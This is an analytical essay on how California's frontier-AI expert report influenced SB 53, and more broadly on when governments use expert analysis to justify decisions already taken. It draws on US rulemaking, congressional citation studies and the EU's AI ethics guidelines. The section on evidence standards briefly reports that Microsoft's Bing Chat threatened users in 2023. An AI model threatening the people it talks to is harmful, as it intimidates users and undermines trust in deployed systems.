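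The same day, he announced a panel to supply that analysis. Its leaders would be the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

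The lack of evidence was probably not the only reason for the veto. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry to defeat SB 1047. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the bill could still be amended (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Newsom had called for safety protocols while vetoing a bill that mainly required developers to adopt and publish them.

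Newsom may also have chosen experts who already agreed with him. Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, was an outside reviewer of the panel's draft, but his role only partly answers this concern because reviewers have less control over a report than its leaders do.

### How SB 53 grew

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models planned its work around the legislative calendar. In its *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024), the group promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by summer, for both the governor and the Legislature.

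Wiener started work on the new bill before the working group published its draft on March 18. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the bill to January 7 and his first amendments to February 27. Through the spring, the bill covered only CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Both had been in SB 1047. When the Senate approved the bill ten weeks after the draft came out, it still dealt with whistleblowers and computing resources, as Miller (2025) reported in *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers*.

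The final report came out on June 17. On July 8, Wiener greatly expanded the bill with amendments that required developers to publish safety protocols, issue a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The advocacy group Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations. An Assembly committee added more requirements in mid-July, and amendments on September 5 removed or weakened several of them. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

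The main provisions appeared after the report, so the bill may have drawn directly on it. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that Wiener had wanted these provisions all along and was waiting for the governor's own experts to give them credibility.

### The report and the law compared

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They offered eight broad principles and some more specific advice, so deciding whether the law "adopted" them takes some interpretation. For example, they favoured mandatory incident reports but named no deadline. The table compares their advice with both bills.

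| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Safety protocols, public in redacted form | Disclosure of safety, security, testing, training data and downstream use | Large developers publish a safety framework and a risk summary for each new frontier model |
| Incident reporting | Developers report within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, and the public may report too |
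| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting noncompliance | Consider covering dangers that break no law, and weigh including contractors | Covers catastrophic dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Scope | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | No single metric, no generic test of company size, regular updating | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
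| Outside evaluation | Compulsory audits | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |

The law follows the report most closely on transparency, but only for catastrophic risks. Bommasani and colleagues identified five areas where developers disclosed too little. SB 53 covers safety practices, cybersecurity and testing before release. It leaves out the sources of training data, which another California law partly covers, and the effects of models once people use them. Developers had scored worst on those effects in a 2024 transparency index, averaging 15%.

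The law combines compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as recommended. The September amendments narrowed what counts as an incident. The July version of the bill included any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), but the final law includes a theft only if it results in death or injury. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, and the bill's opponents wanted roughly the same thing, so the text doesn't show which of them persuaded Wiener.

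The September amendments also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including the specialists companies hire to test their models by attacking them. This weakened the bill but didn't contradict the report, which had left open whether to protect contractors and described drawbacks either way.

The law departs furthest from the report on outside evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues called it essential, because developers alone can't fully understand their models' risks. They also described a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, whom companies can currently ban or sue for testing models without permission. SB 53 has no safe harbour, and it lost its audit requirement in September. A developer must disclose how it uses outside evaluators, but can comply by saying it uses none.

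### Evidence that the report changed the text

The invented hospital case earlier depended on a memo in which an analyst gave a report as the reason for an amendment, and SB 53 has a similar document. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives reasons for each group of amendments that Wiener had agreed to make, several of them quoted from the expert report.

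The audits are the most prominent example. The July 8 text didn't require any, and the committee's analyst noted that it had not yet addressed what the report said about them. The analyst then quoted the report twice at length and announced that Wiener had agreed to annual audits starting in 2030. The delay also drew on the report, which had recorded complaints from the public that the auditing profession was immature.

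The report may still not have been the cause. SB 1047 had included audits, and so did a similar New York bill. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also authored two other bills on AI auditing. A committee that already favoured audits would have had good reason to quote an expert report that supported them. The committee's audits also match the report less closely than the quotations suggest. Bommasani and colleagues were praising evaluators with no commercial ties to developers, who would look for dangers in the models, whereas the committee's auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own safety protocol.

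A less prominent amendment is better evidence that lawmakers used the report directly. Under the July version of the bill, only the Attorney General would have seen the incident reports. The analyst quoted the working group on the value of sharing such information, and "in response" Wiener agreed to a yearly public summary with names removed. The analyst cited no other source for this idea. The final law kept the yearly summary, although it now goes to the Legislature and the governor. The committee also used examples from the report to argue that developers should disclose their capability thresholds, the test results at which they would treat a model as dangerous. The final law includes a simpler form of that requirement.

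The analyst attributed the 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies to a comparison with New York's bill rather than to the report. That bill gave developers 72 hours to report any incident.

### The revenue line

The revenue rule shows how a report can prompt a change its authors advised against. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it might work best as an easy first filter. The committee's analyst cited this passage to justify a second test, limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The figure came from a transparency proposal Anthropic published on July 7.

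But in the same chapter, Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic tests of company size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. They wanted any second test to measure something closer to the danger, such as results on risk evaluations or the number of people affected. The committee accepted the criticism of compute but adopted a remedy that the report had also criticised.

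In September, the revenue threshold rose to $500 million. Under the July version of the bill, a company with $300 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to publish a full safety protocol and the results of its risk assessments. Under the final law, the same company must report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but its public report on the model only has to include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

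Both supporters and opponents of the bill cited the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on September 11, reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report's warning about company size to argue against the bill. They also claimed that the working group had warned against the bill's level of disclosure. The passage they quoted gives this claim little support, because it was about publishing specific vulnerabilities, while the bill asked for confidential summaries to a state office.

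### What would the law have contained anyway?

SB 1047 is the best available guide to what Senator Scott Wiener would have proposed without the report. It already had published safety protocols, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, audits, CalCompute and the 10^26 threshold, which came from the 2023 executive order. Wiener can't have got any of these ideas from the report. Two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, which makes those commitments another source for the bill.

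New York is a second comparison. By mid-July 2025, its legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which also required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Bommasani and colleagues mention that New York's effort was already under way, so it didn't depend on their final report. The committee found two requirements in SB 53 that the New York bill lacked and the working group had recommended: a transparency report for each released model and an internal channel for employees' concerns. SB 53 also had a procedure for updating its definitions, which the report had urged. These differences give a rough estimate of what the report added to the text. The additions are worth having, but most of the law's design would probably have existed without the report.

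The report may have had more effect on what Wiener left out of SB 53. The bill doesn't require a shutdown capability, prohibit dangerous releases or create a new state board, all of which SB 1047 would have done. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 implemented the working group's approach through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. However, the veto of SB 1047 also gave Wiener an obvious reason to write a milder bill. Bommasani and colleagues hadn't argued against mandates, and they wrote that transparency was often insufficient without some way to verify what companies disclosed.

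Lobbying most likely explains the September cuts. According to the committee's September analysis, the amendments were meant to address opposition concerns. Besides ending the audits and raising the revenue threshold, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made assessments of internally used models confidential, and removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope. Several of these changes conflicted with the report's emphasis on independent verification and oversight of models that companies use internally.

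Nobody has established who asked for which cut. Wiener told reporters for San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. His office declined to name the people and organisations involved, and a request for legislative records produced only letters sent to committees. Wiener has thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", so some of the changes may have come from the governor's office.

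### Did the report justify a decision already made?

Commissioning the report could justify the veto, even though the report itself didn't exist yet. By appointing experts on the day of the veto, Newsom could reject the bill without appearing to reject regulation, and he could wait until the next session to say what he would accept.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also fit poorly with his later decision to sign SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, yet SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with very large revenues. He had also objected that SB 1047 applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting, as does SB 53. If these objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed both bills.

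The report also contained little analysis of AI's trajectory. Bommasani and colleagues summarised recent improvements in AI, largely from an international review and companies' own safety documents, and noted that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid. Much of the rest drew lessons from the history of tobacco, energy and the early internet. This is reasonable material for a policy report, but it doesn't forecast what AI systems will be able to do.

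The burden on companies had clearly changed. Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation led to death, serious damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, which would be at least $10 million for a model above the bill's cost threshold. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the new bill, and several trade groups asked for amendments instead of opposing it outright. National politics had also changed. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) contrasted the expert report with a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. A governor who wanted to stand up to President Trump had a reason, largely unrelated to the report's evidence, to sign an AI law.

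When Newsom signed the law, his office called it "responsive to the recommendations" of the working group and published a supportive statement from the group's three leaders (California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025)). The leaders were more measured, writing that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Wiener had also used the report to support the bill, repeatedly calling it Governor Newsom's working group report in his July statement to the committee. That would have made it awkward for Newsom to veto the bill for lack of evidence a second time.

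This is legitimating use, but the law might not have passed without it. If Newsom would not have signed any frontier AI bill without an expert report behind it, California has the law partly because the report exists. In that case, his decision would have depended on the panel's prestige and general support for regulation, and hardly at all on its particular findings, so another respected panel could have served just as well. Nobody knows whether Newsom would still have signed if the panel had advised against legislation.

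The bill's opening findings are an example of legitimating use. In the July text, they state that the working group "has recommended sound principles" and repeat several of those principles almost verbatim. One principle in the report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. The bill has the same sentence without third-party evaluations. The drafters evidently worked from the report's text and removed an item that the bill did not then require. Such findings impose no duties, so the borrowed sentences show that the drafters had read the report, but not that it changed what the law requires.

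### "Trust but verify" and the evidence dilemma

The report also gave the two sides some common language. Its motto was "trust but verify", an old phrase from Cold War arms control. Encode used it to promote the July amendments, as did Anthropic in its letter of support and the working group's leaders when Newsom signed the bill. The phrase suited a compromise because supporters of regulation could stress verification while companies stressed trust. By September, the law still required disclosures but had lost most of the means of checking them.

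It is harder to tell whether the phrase changed anyone's thinking. Companies were already publishing safety frameworks, and New York's legislators reached a similar design, so the idea of regulating through disclosure was already available. The report probably helped people who disagreed about SB 1047 describe the new bill in the same terms.

A second concept, the "evidence dilemma", reached the bill's papers less directly. It came from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by Bengio and published in January 2025. Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave them unprepared when a serious risk arrives. Bommasani and colleagues quoted the passage, and the committee's analyst quoted it in both analyses, including on the first page of the July one. The analyst also used the international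 report's classification of AI risks and its projections of how fast training compute would grow.

The dilemma supports neither side, since acting too early and acting too late both carry risks. In July, though, the analyst used it to answer critics who thought there was too little evidence to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed partly resolving the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting. SB 53 follows that approach, which may be the report's most useful intellectual contribution to the law.

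The analyst also wrote that Newsom's veto had emphasised the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma. Newsom never used the term in his veto message, which he wrote about four months before the international review appeared. Within a year, the analyst was using the experts' concept to describe his decision. This is a small but unusually clear sign of the concept's influence, although it shows only that one analyst had absorbed the idea. Legislators may not have noticed it.

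The bill left out some of the experts' caution. Bommasani and colleagues, summarising the international review, wrote that the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "unclear but growing". The bill's findings list the same three dangers but refer only to "growing evidence". This is an example of the lost qualifications that Weiss had warned about, though the shorter version isn't false, since the working group also reported that the evidence had strengthened between its draft and its final report.

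### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its compute threshold has already become a problem. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below it. If McCandlish counted compute from the same stages of training as the law does, these models aren't "frontier models" under the law, which doesn't require transparency reports on them. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that compute thresholds might need very frequent updates as algorithms improved.

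In the July 2025 version of the bill, the Attorney General could have changed the definition by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and only the Legislature can act on them. The first yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are also not due until 2027. In the law's first year, the evidence it was supposed to generate has therefore gone mostly to state officials, and legislators still lack the summaries that would help them decide whether to strengthen it.

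## When does expert analysis serve to justify a decision already made?

Newsom's panel influenced some of the text of SB 53, but governments also commission a great deal of research that they then ignore. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell concludes that governments gain something from expertise even when the findings change nothing. Research is usually said to be ignored because voters want something else, officials have no time to read it, or researchers study the wrong questions. Boswell thinks each explanation is partly true, but that none of them explains why governments keep paying for research. The British civil service's spending on policy research rose to about £1.4 billion a year in the early 2000s.

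### Showing competence and winning arguments

Boswell divides legitimating use into two kinds. Knowledge has a legitimising function when a government body uses it to show that it is competent to decide, and a substantiating function when the body uses it to support its position in a dispute. An AI agency that announces a board of eminent scientists is showing competence, and it gets much of the benefit on the day of the announcement, whatever the board later advises. By contrast, a minister who quotes a study against a proposed ban needs the study's conclusion to support that position.

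Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, expects an organisation's use of research to depend on how it earns support. A vaccination agency is judged by visible results, such as how many children catch measles, so it has a strong reason to look for research that improves its work. Other organisations win support mainly through what they announce and decide, because few people can observe the effects. They have more reason to display expertise, especially when rivals want their powers. Both types may use research to back a position if the policy is contested and their opponents accept evidence as a way to settle it, but in a dispute about values, public support matters more than research.

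| | Direct use | Showing competence | Backing a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Boswell expects it | The organisation answers for results and knows it lacks information | Outsiders judge the organisation by its statements, and they value research | The policy is contested, and both sides accept evidence as decisive |
| Research topics | Problems the organisation is trying to fix | Only loosely related to its policies | The points in dispute |
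| Officials' interest | They follow the findings closely | They have little contact with the researchers | They want the conclusions but not the details |
| Publicity | They don't mind whether anyone notices | They advertise widely | They publicise whatever helps their case |

Boswell tested the theory on the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to improve policy by supplying research on immigration and asylum. The Commission gave the network a very broad remit and at first wanted it to consist of well-known independent researchers, but most national interior ministries preferred to send officials. The first study, on how immigration affected European societies, proved so controversial that the Commission cancelled its launch in 2005 and released it the next year after heavy editing. A study of asylum reception came out after the relevant law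 was already in force. Few Commission staff outside the network's coordinators knew about the studies, but the Commission printed glossy brochures to promote them.

These are mostly signs that the Commission was trying to show its competence. From about 2004, however, it began to choose narrower topics. Some were timed for planned legislation, and others helped it support positions that national governments resisted. Boswell chose this case because symbolic use was likely there, and relied on nine interviews, a ten-person questionnaire, documents and three meetings. The case therefore illustrates the theory but is weak evidence of how common such use is.

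AI regulators seem to meet the conditions for both kinds of legitimating use. A new AI safety office can't easily point to results, because success mostly means a disaster didn't happen. AI policy is also contested, and people on every side claim scientific support. If Boswell is right, governments probably commission a good deal of AI advice to look credible or to support a position. The fact that an agency publicizes a report is weak evidence of this, though, because an agency that changed its mind because of the report would also have good reason to publicize it.

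### Comments that agencies cite and reject

American federal agencies have to explain in writing how they assessed the public comments on a proposed rule, which makes their citations easier to check than most. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

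According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". A large trade association can afford to sue, so an agency has reason to answer its comment carefully even if it thinks the comment is wrong. *When Will They Listen?*, an earlier study of economically important rules, fits this account. It found that agencies gave their longest answers to legal objections, which rarely changed the policy.

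That study also found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, more than the one-third that Love's figure implies. But it counted issues, whereas Love counted citations, and it included requests for clearer wording, which succeeded more than half the time. Requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often.

The two-thirds figure does not measure the share of citations that are legitimating use. The law requires only that an agency read a comment with an open mind, and the agency may do so and still find it unpersuasive. Commenters also contradict each other. If one group wants a 15-day deadline and another wants 30 days, the agency has to reject at least one proposal, and it will cite both. A comment can also be used directly without changing the text, by persuading an agency to keep a clause it was about to drop.

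Not all of the remaining third can be direct use either. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports that most of the individual duties in a proposed rule never reach the final version. With so much rewriting, an agency will sometimes make a change for its own reasons and credit a commenter who happened to ask for it.

Love's result is a problem for studies that treat citations as a sign of influence. Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) counts how often the Securities and Exchange Commission cited comments from members of Congress in its final rules. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs than to other members, but it was more responsive to higher-quality comments. Good arguments may have persuaded it, but if Love is right, it may also have cited good comments because leaving them unanswered would be dangerous in court. So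 if a final AI rule cites a research centre's comment six times, the centre should not report each citation as a success. At Love's average rate, only two would come with any change to the binding text, and the centre would still have to show that its comment caused those changes.

### Two parties, two scientific literatures

A congressional committee has no comparable duty to answer the evidence against its position, so it can cite whatever it likes. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared the scientific papers cited by each political side in 49,345 committee documents, sorted by which party controlled the committee, and in 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides.

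That figure exaggerates the division, because a paper cited only once can't be cited by both sides. Furnas and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap there would be if party made no difference, keeping the number of citations to each paper the same. They got 12 to 13%, so the real overlap was a little under half of what chance would produce. They also compared actual and expected overlap for just the papers with at least two citations. In Congress, 31.1% of these were cited under both parties, compared with an expected 58.7%. Among think tanks, the share was 20.5%, compared with an expected 50.6%.

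Furnas and colleagues checked whether the parties might cite different papers only because they work on different subjects. They matched documents with nearly identical titles and found a gap of similar size. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely about employment. They cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

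We would expect such low overlap if each side had started with its conclusion and looked for support. But a legislator who sincerely cares most about unemployment will also read mostly about unemployment, and may change course because of what the research says. Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate "substantive" from "strategic" uses. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers use research to justify decisions they have already made. It is stronger evidence that neither side weighs all the relevant research before taking a position.

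Some of the selection probably happens before anyone chooses a paper. The committee documents include witnesses' written statements from hearings, and the majority party chooses most witnesses. A chair who invites an economist known for research on job losses will get citations to papers on job losses without having read them. Committees also prefer think tanks on their own side, which has a similar effect.

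The division seems especially deep in computer science, the field closest to AI. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that both sides cited the same computer science papers at only 20 to 25% of the rate expected by chance, compared with about half the expected rate for economics. The data cover congressional documents only up to the start of 2021, before most legislators had thought about frontier models, and much of computer science has nothing to do with AI. Papers that both sides cited also tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints. Much AI policy research is recent and unreviewed, so even good work may take years to reach both parties.

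### Europe's expert group and "ethics washing"

According to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy and investment recommendations. The group's 52 members included people from companies, universities and campaign organisations. It published the guidelines in April 2019 as a voluntary framework for "trustworthy AI".

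One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately attacked the guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them a case of "ethical white-washing" and argued that companies organise ethical debates to buy time and distract the public. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't adopt, quoted this argument and agreed with it. He was also disappointed with the final version (Häggström 2019).

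Metzinger's main complaint was about red lines, the uses of AI that the guidelines would prohibit. In slides for the European Parliament a few weeks earlier, Metzinger (2019) had reported that no non-negotiable red lines were left and that industry dominated the guidelines. Other members also described the negotiations to journalists for AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. In extracts reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

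The critics' case grew stronger in February 2020, when the Commission published a White Paper setting out its plans for AI policy. Two members of the group assessed it in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* and reported that some colleagues were asking why the group had worked for a year and a half only for the Commission to ignore most of its detailed proposals. At that point the group fitted Boswell's description of showing competence quite well. It was large and prestigious, the Commission had publicised it widely, and its detailed advice seemed to have had little effect.

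The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes this harder to maintain. Its *Recital 27* refers to the guidelines and lists their seven principles: human control of AI systems, reliability and security, privacy and good data management, openness about how the systems work, fair treatment of people, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for the results.

A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but creates no duties, and this one describes the principles as non-binding. In the version of the EU AI Act that national representatives endorsed in February 2024, it was numbered 14a, which suggests that negotiators inserted it between existing paragraphs. By itself, it resembles the opening findings of SB 53, where the drafters borrowed experts' words without changing what the law required. Another recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7*, goes slightly further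 by stating that the common rules for high-risk AI systems should take the guidelines into account.

The binding articles are better evidence. They require developers of high-risk systems to meet standards for data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness, which correspond to four of the seven principles. The Act leaves environmental well-being, another of the principles, mostly to voluntary codes for these systems. Many other lists of AI principles from those years had similar headings, so the match doesn't prove that the group was the source.

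The Act also bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. So the EU did eventually draw red lines, although Metzinger had seen them disappear from the guidelines. If companies hoped that voluntary ethics would replace law, they failed, since the Commission proposed binding legislation in April 2021, two years after the guidelines came out. The guidelines may have delayed that proposal, or sped it up by giving the drafters a structure to start from. In *Laying down the law on AI* (2019), Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, supported the guidelines but insisted that they could only be a first step.

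Metzinger's charge therefore seems a fair description of how the Commission first used the guidelines. An observer in 2020 would have had good reason to call this legitimating use. By 2024, the group's work had probably also helped to shape binding rules, which would have been very hard to foresee when the White Paper came out.

### How much evidence should a regulator need?

The expert group's critics thought that ethics was a way to postpone regulation. Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy have since drawn similar criticism. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can serve to delay regulation. They cite the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which both emphasised scientific uncertainty long after there was reason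 to act.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, made the opposing case in 2024. He argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He thought discussion of that risk still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

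There are arguments for this position, even if it also serves as an excuse for delay. A rule imposes costs whether or not the danger is real, and speculation about future harms could justify almost any restriction. Casado's firm would gain from lighter regulation, so his argument deserves careful checking, but the firm's interest doesn't make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose about their systems. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects of AI are also much harder to measure than others. A system can also run well for a long time before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

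A simple calculation shows why the two sides find it hard to settle this. Suppose that a reporting rule costs companies $10 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion. If p is the yearly probability of the accident without the rule, the expected benefit is

0.5 × p × $10 billion

The rule's benefits exceed its costs when p is above 0.2%. At 0.2%, there is a 98% chance of ten years without an accident, so a decade of safe operation would hardly distinguish a risk that justifies the rule from no risk at all. This supports Casper and colleagues, because a regulator who waited for accidents would wait too long. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody could tell whether p was 0.2% or a hundred times smaller.

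The calculation also suggests that the standard of evidence should depend on the rule. If the rule cost $1 billion a year, it would be worthwhile only if p were above 20%. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues took roughly this view in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague. They also object that five of the seventeen, including Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led California's expert panel, had not disclosed company positions. A note later added to the article said that several of them had unlisted affiliations but didn't specify which.

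The two groups have since recommended similar measures. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues proposed using policy to generate evidence. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Evidence at the Core* summarises their proposals, which include testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, reports of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as warnings. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study AI risks.

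The two articles still differ in emphasis on what governments should do before that evidence arrives, and neither can say how much evidence would justify a costly rule. But their agreement gives a practical way to recognise delay. A company that says there is too little evidence to regulate, and also lobbies against incident reporting, is probably trying to postpone regulation. If it supports incident reporting and opposes only expensive audits, it may be weighing costs. It would help to ask such companies in advance what finding would change their minds.

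### Companies' influence on the evidence

A government that wants to justify a decision needs experts who seem independent, and AI companies have some influence over who those experts are. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) are concerned about regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that goes against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts from academia, government and civil society about how companies exert influence in the United States.

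| How companies exert influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering discussion towards some problems and standards and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy: dealing directly with policymakers, especially legislators | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing research agendas or promoting particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to share, withhold or emphasise | 9 |

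The counts measure what the interviewees worried about, not how often these methods succeed. None of the three groups in the sample was from industry. With only 17 interviews, a difference of three or four means little. Wei and colleagues also stress that some industry participation is desirable, because companies know things about their systems that regulators don't.

Academic capture complicates the distinction between direct and legitimating use. In Boswell's account, a government already has a position and looks for research to support it. But suppose a company funds a university institute, which publishes a sincere but one-sided study of the costs of audits. An official with no fixed opinion reads the study closely and removes an audit requirement from a bill. This is direct use by every sign in Boswell's table. The resulting law could still be worse than one from a minister who had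 decided on audits for good reasons and then looked for a study to quote.

Evidence that a report changed a decision therefore doesn't show that the report improved it. Wei and colleagues recommend non-industry funding for research and more technical expertise inside government. Either would help officials notice what a study left out.

### When a justification becomes a commitment

Citing analysis to justify a decision already made can still have effects, because critics can hold a government to the reasons it gives in public. This is clearest in federal rulemaking, where courts review the reasons an agency stated at the time. For example, an agency might choose a 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents before anyone there has read the study it later cites as justification. If the study turns out to contain a serious error, a company can challenge the rule in court, and the error could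 help overturn it because the agency can't substitute a better reason it thought of later.

Love's two-thirds looks less discouraging given that an agency that rejects a comment still has to say why, and a judge may find the explanation inadequate. Devin Judge-Lord, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that public input is "not just symbolic" because it is related to how durable and legitimate a policy is. His team was still analysing the link between participation and court decisions, and a correlation could arise because agencies take more care over rules that attract many comments.

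When no court reviews the reasons, the pressure is political and usually weaker, as it was for Newsom after his own panel reported. In the case Boswell studied, the Commission told national governments that its migration network would support policymaking, then began scheduling studies for planned laws. EU courts can also consult recitals when a provision's meaning is unclear, so a lawyer in a dispute over human oversight could cite the expert group's guidelines even though they are not binding.

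But governments can withdraw such commitments. In 2021, President Biden directed federal agencies to base decisions on the best available science and data. Tran and colleagues note that President Trump withdrew the directive in 2025 and ordered agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Critics can quote the newer standard against an agency that relaxes an AI rule without good evidence, but also against one that wants to introduce a rule, since much of the evidence on frontier models comes from companies' internal tests, which outsiders can't reproduce.

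A commitment also constrains a government more when it is specific. Almost any policy is compatible with a commitment to "trustworthy AI". California's promise of a yearly summary of AI incidents is much easier to enforce politically, because legislators can see whether they have received it.

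## How do research concepts become the terms lawmakers think in?

The phrase "trustworthy AI" was still in EU law five years after the expert group published its guidelines, though it committed the European Commission to almost nothing specific. Terms often stay in use longer than the reports that introduced them, and officials who use them may never have read those reports. Such terms are the most visible part of conceptual influence, which Weiss called enlightenment.

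A term usually starts with researchers or companies who need a name for a category. Think tanks, journalists and expert panels repeat it because a shared name saves them explaining the category each time. An official who has to title a taskforce or bill then picks the name everybody seems to be using. After that, people argue about how to regulate the category and rarely question whether it was the right one.

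Suppose a legislature sets up a committee on frontier AI. The committee has no reason to invite a witness who wants to discuss a cheap hiring program that rejects older applicants, because the program is not a frontier model. The program goes undiscussed even though no member argued that it was harmless. Limiting the options lawmakers consider is the most important effect a concept can have, and the hardest to prove, because options nobody considered don't appear in any drafts. It is much easier to date the spread of a term.

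### "Frontier AI"

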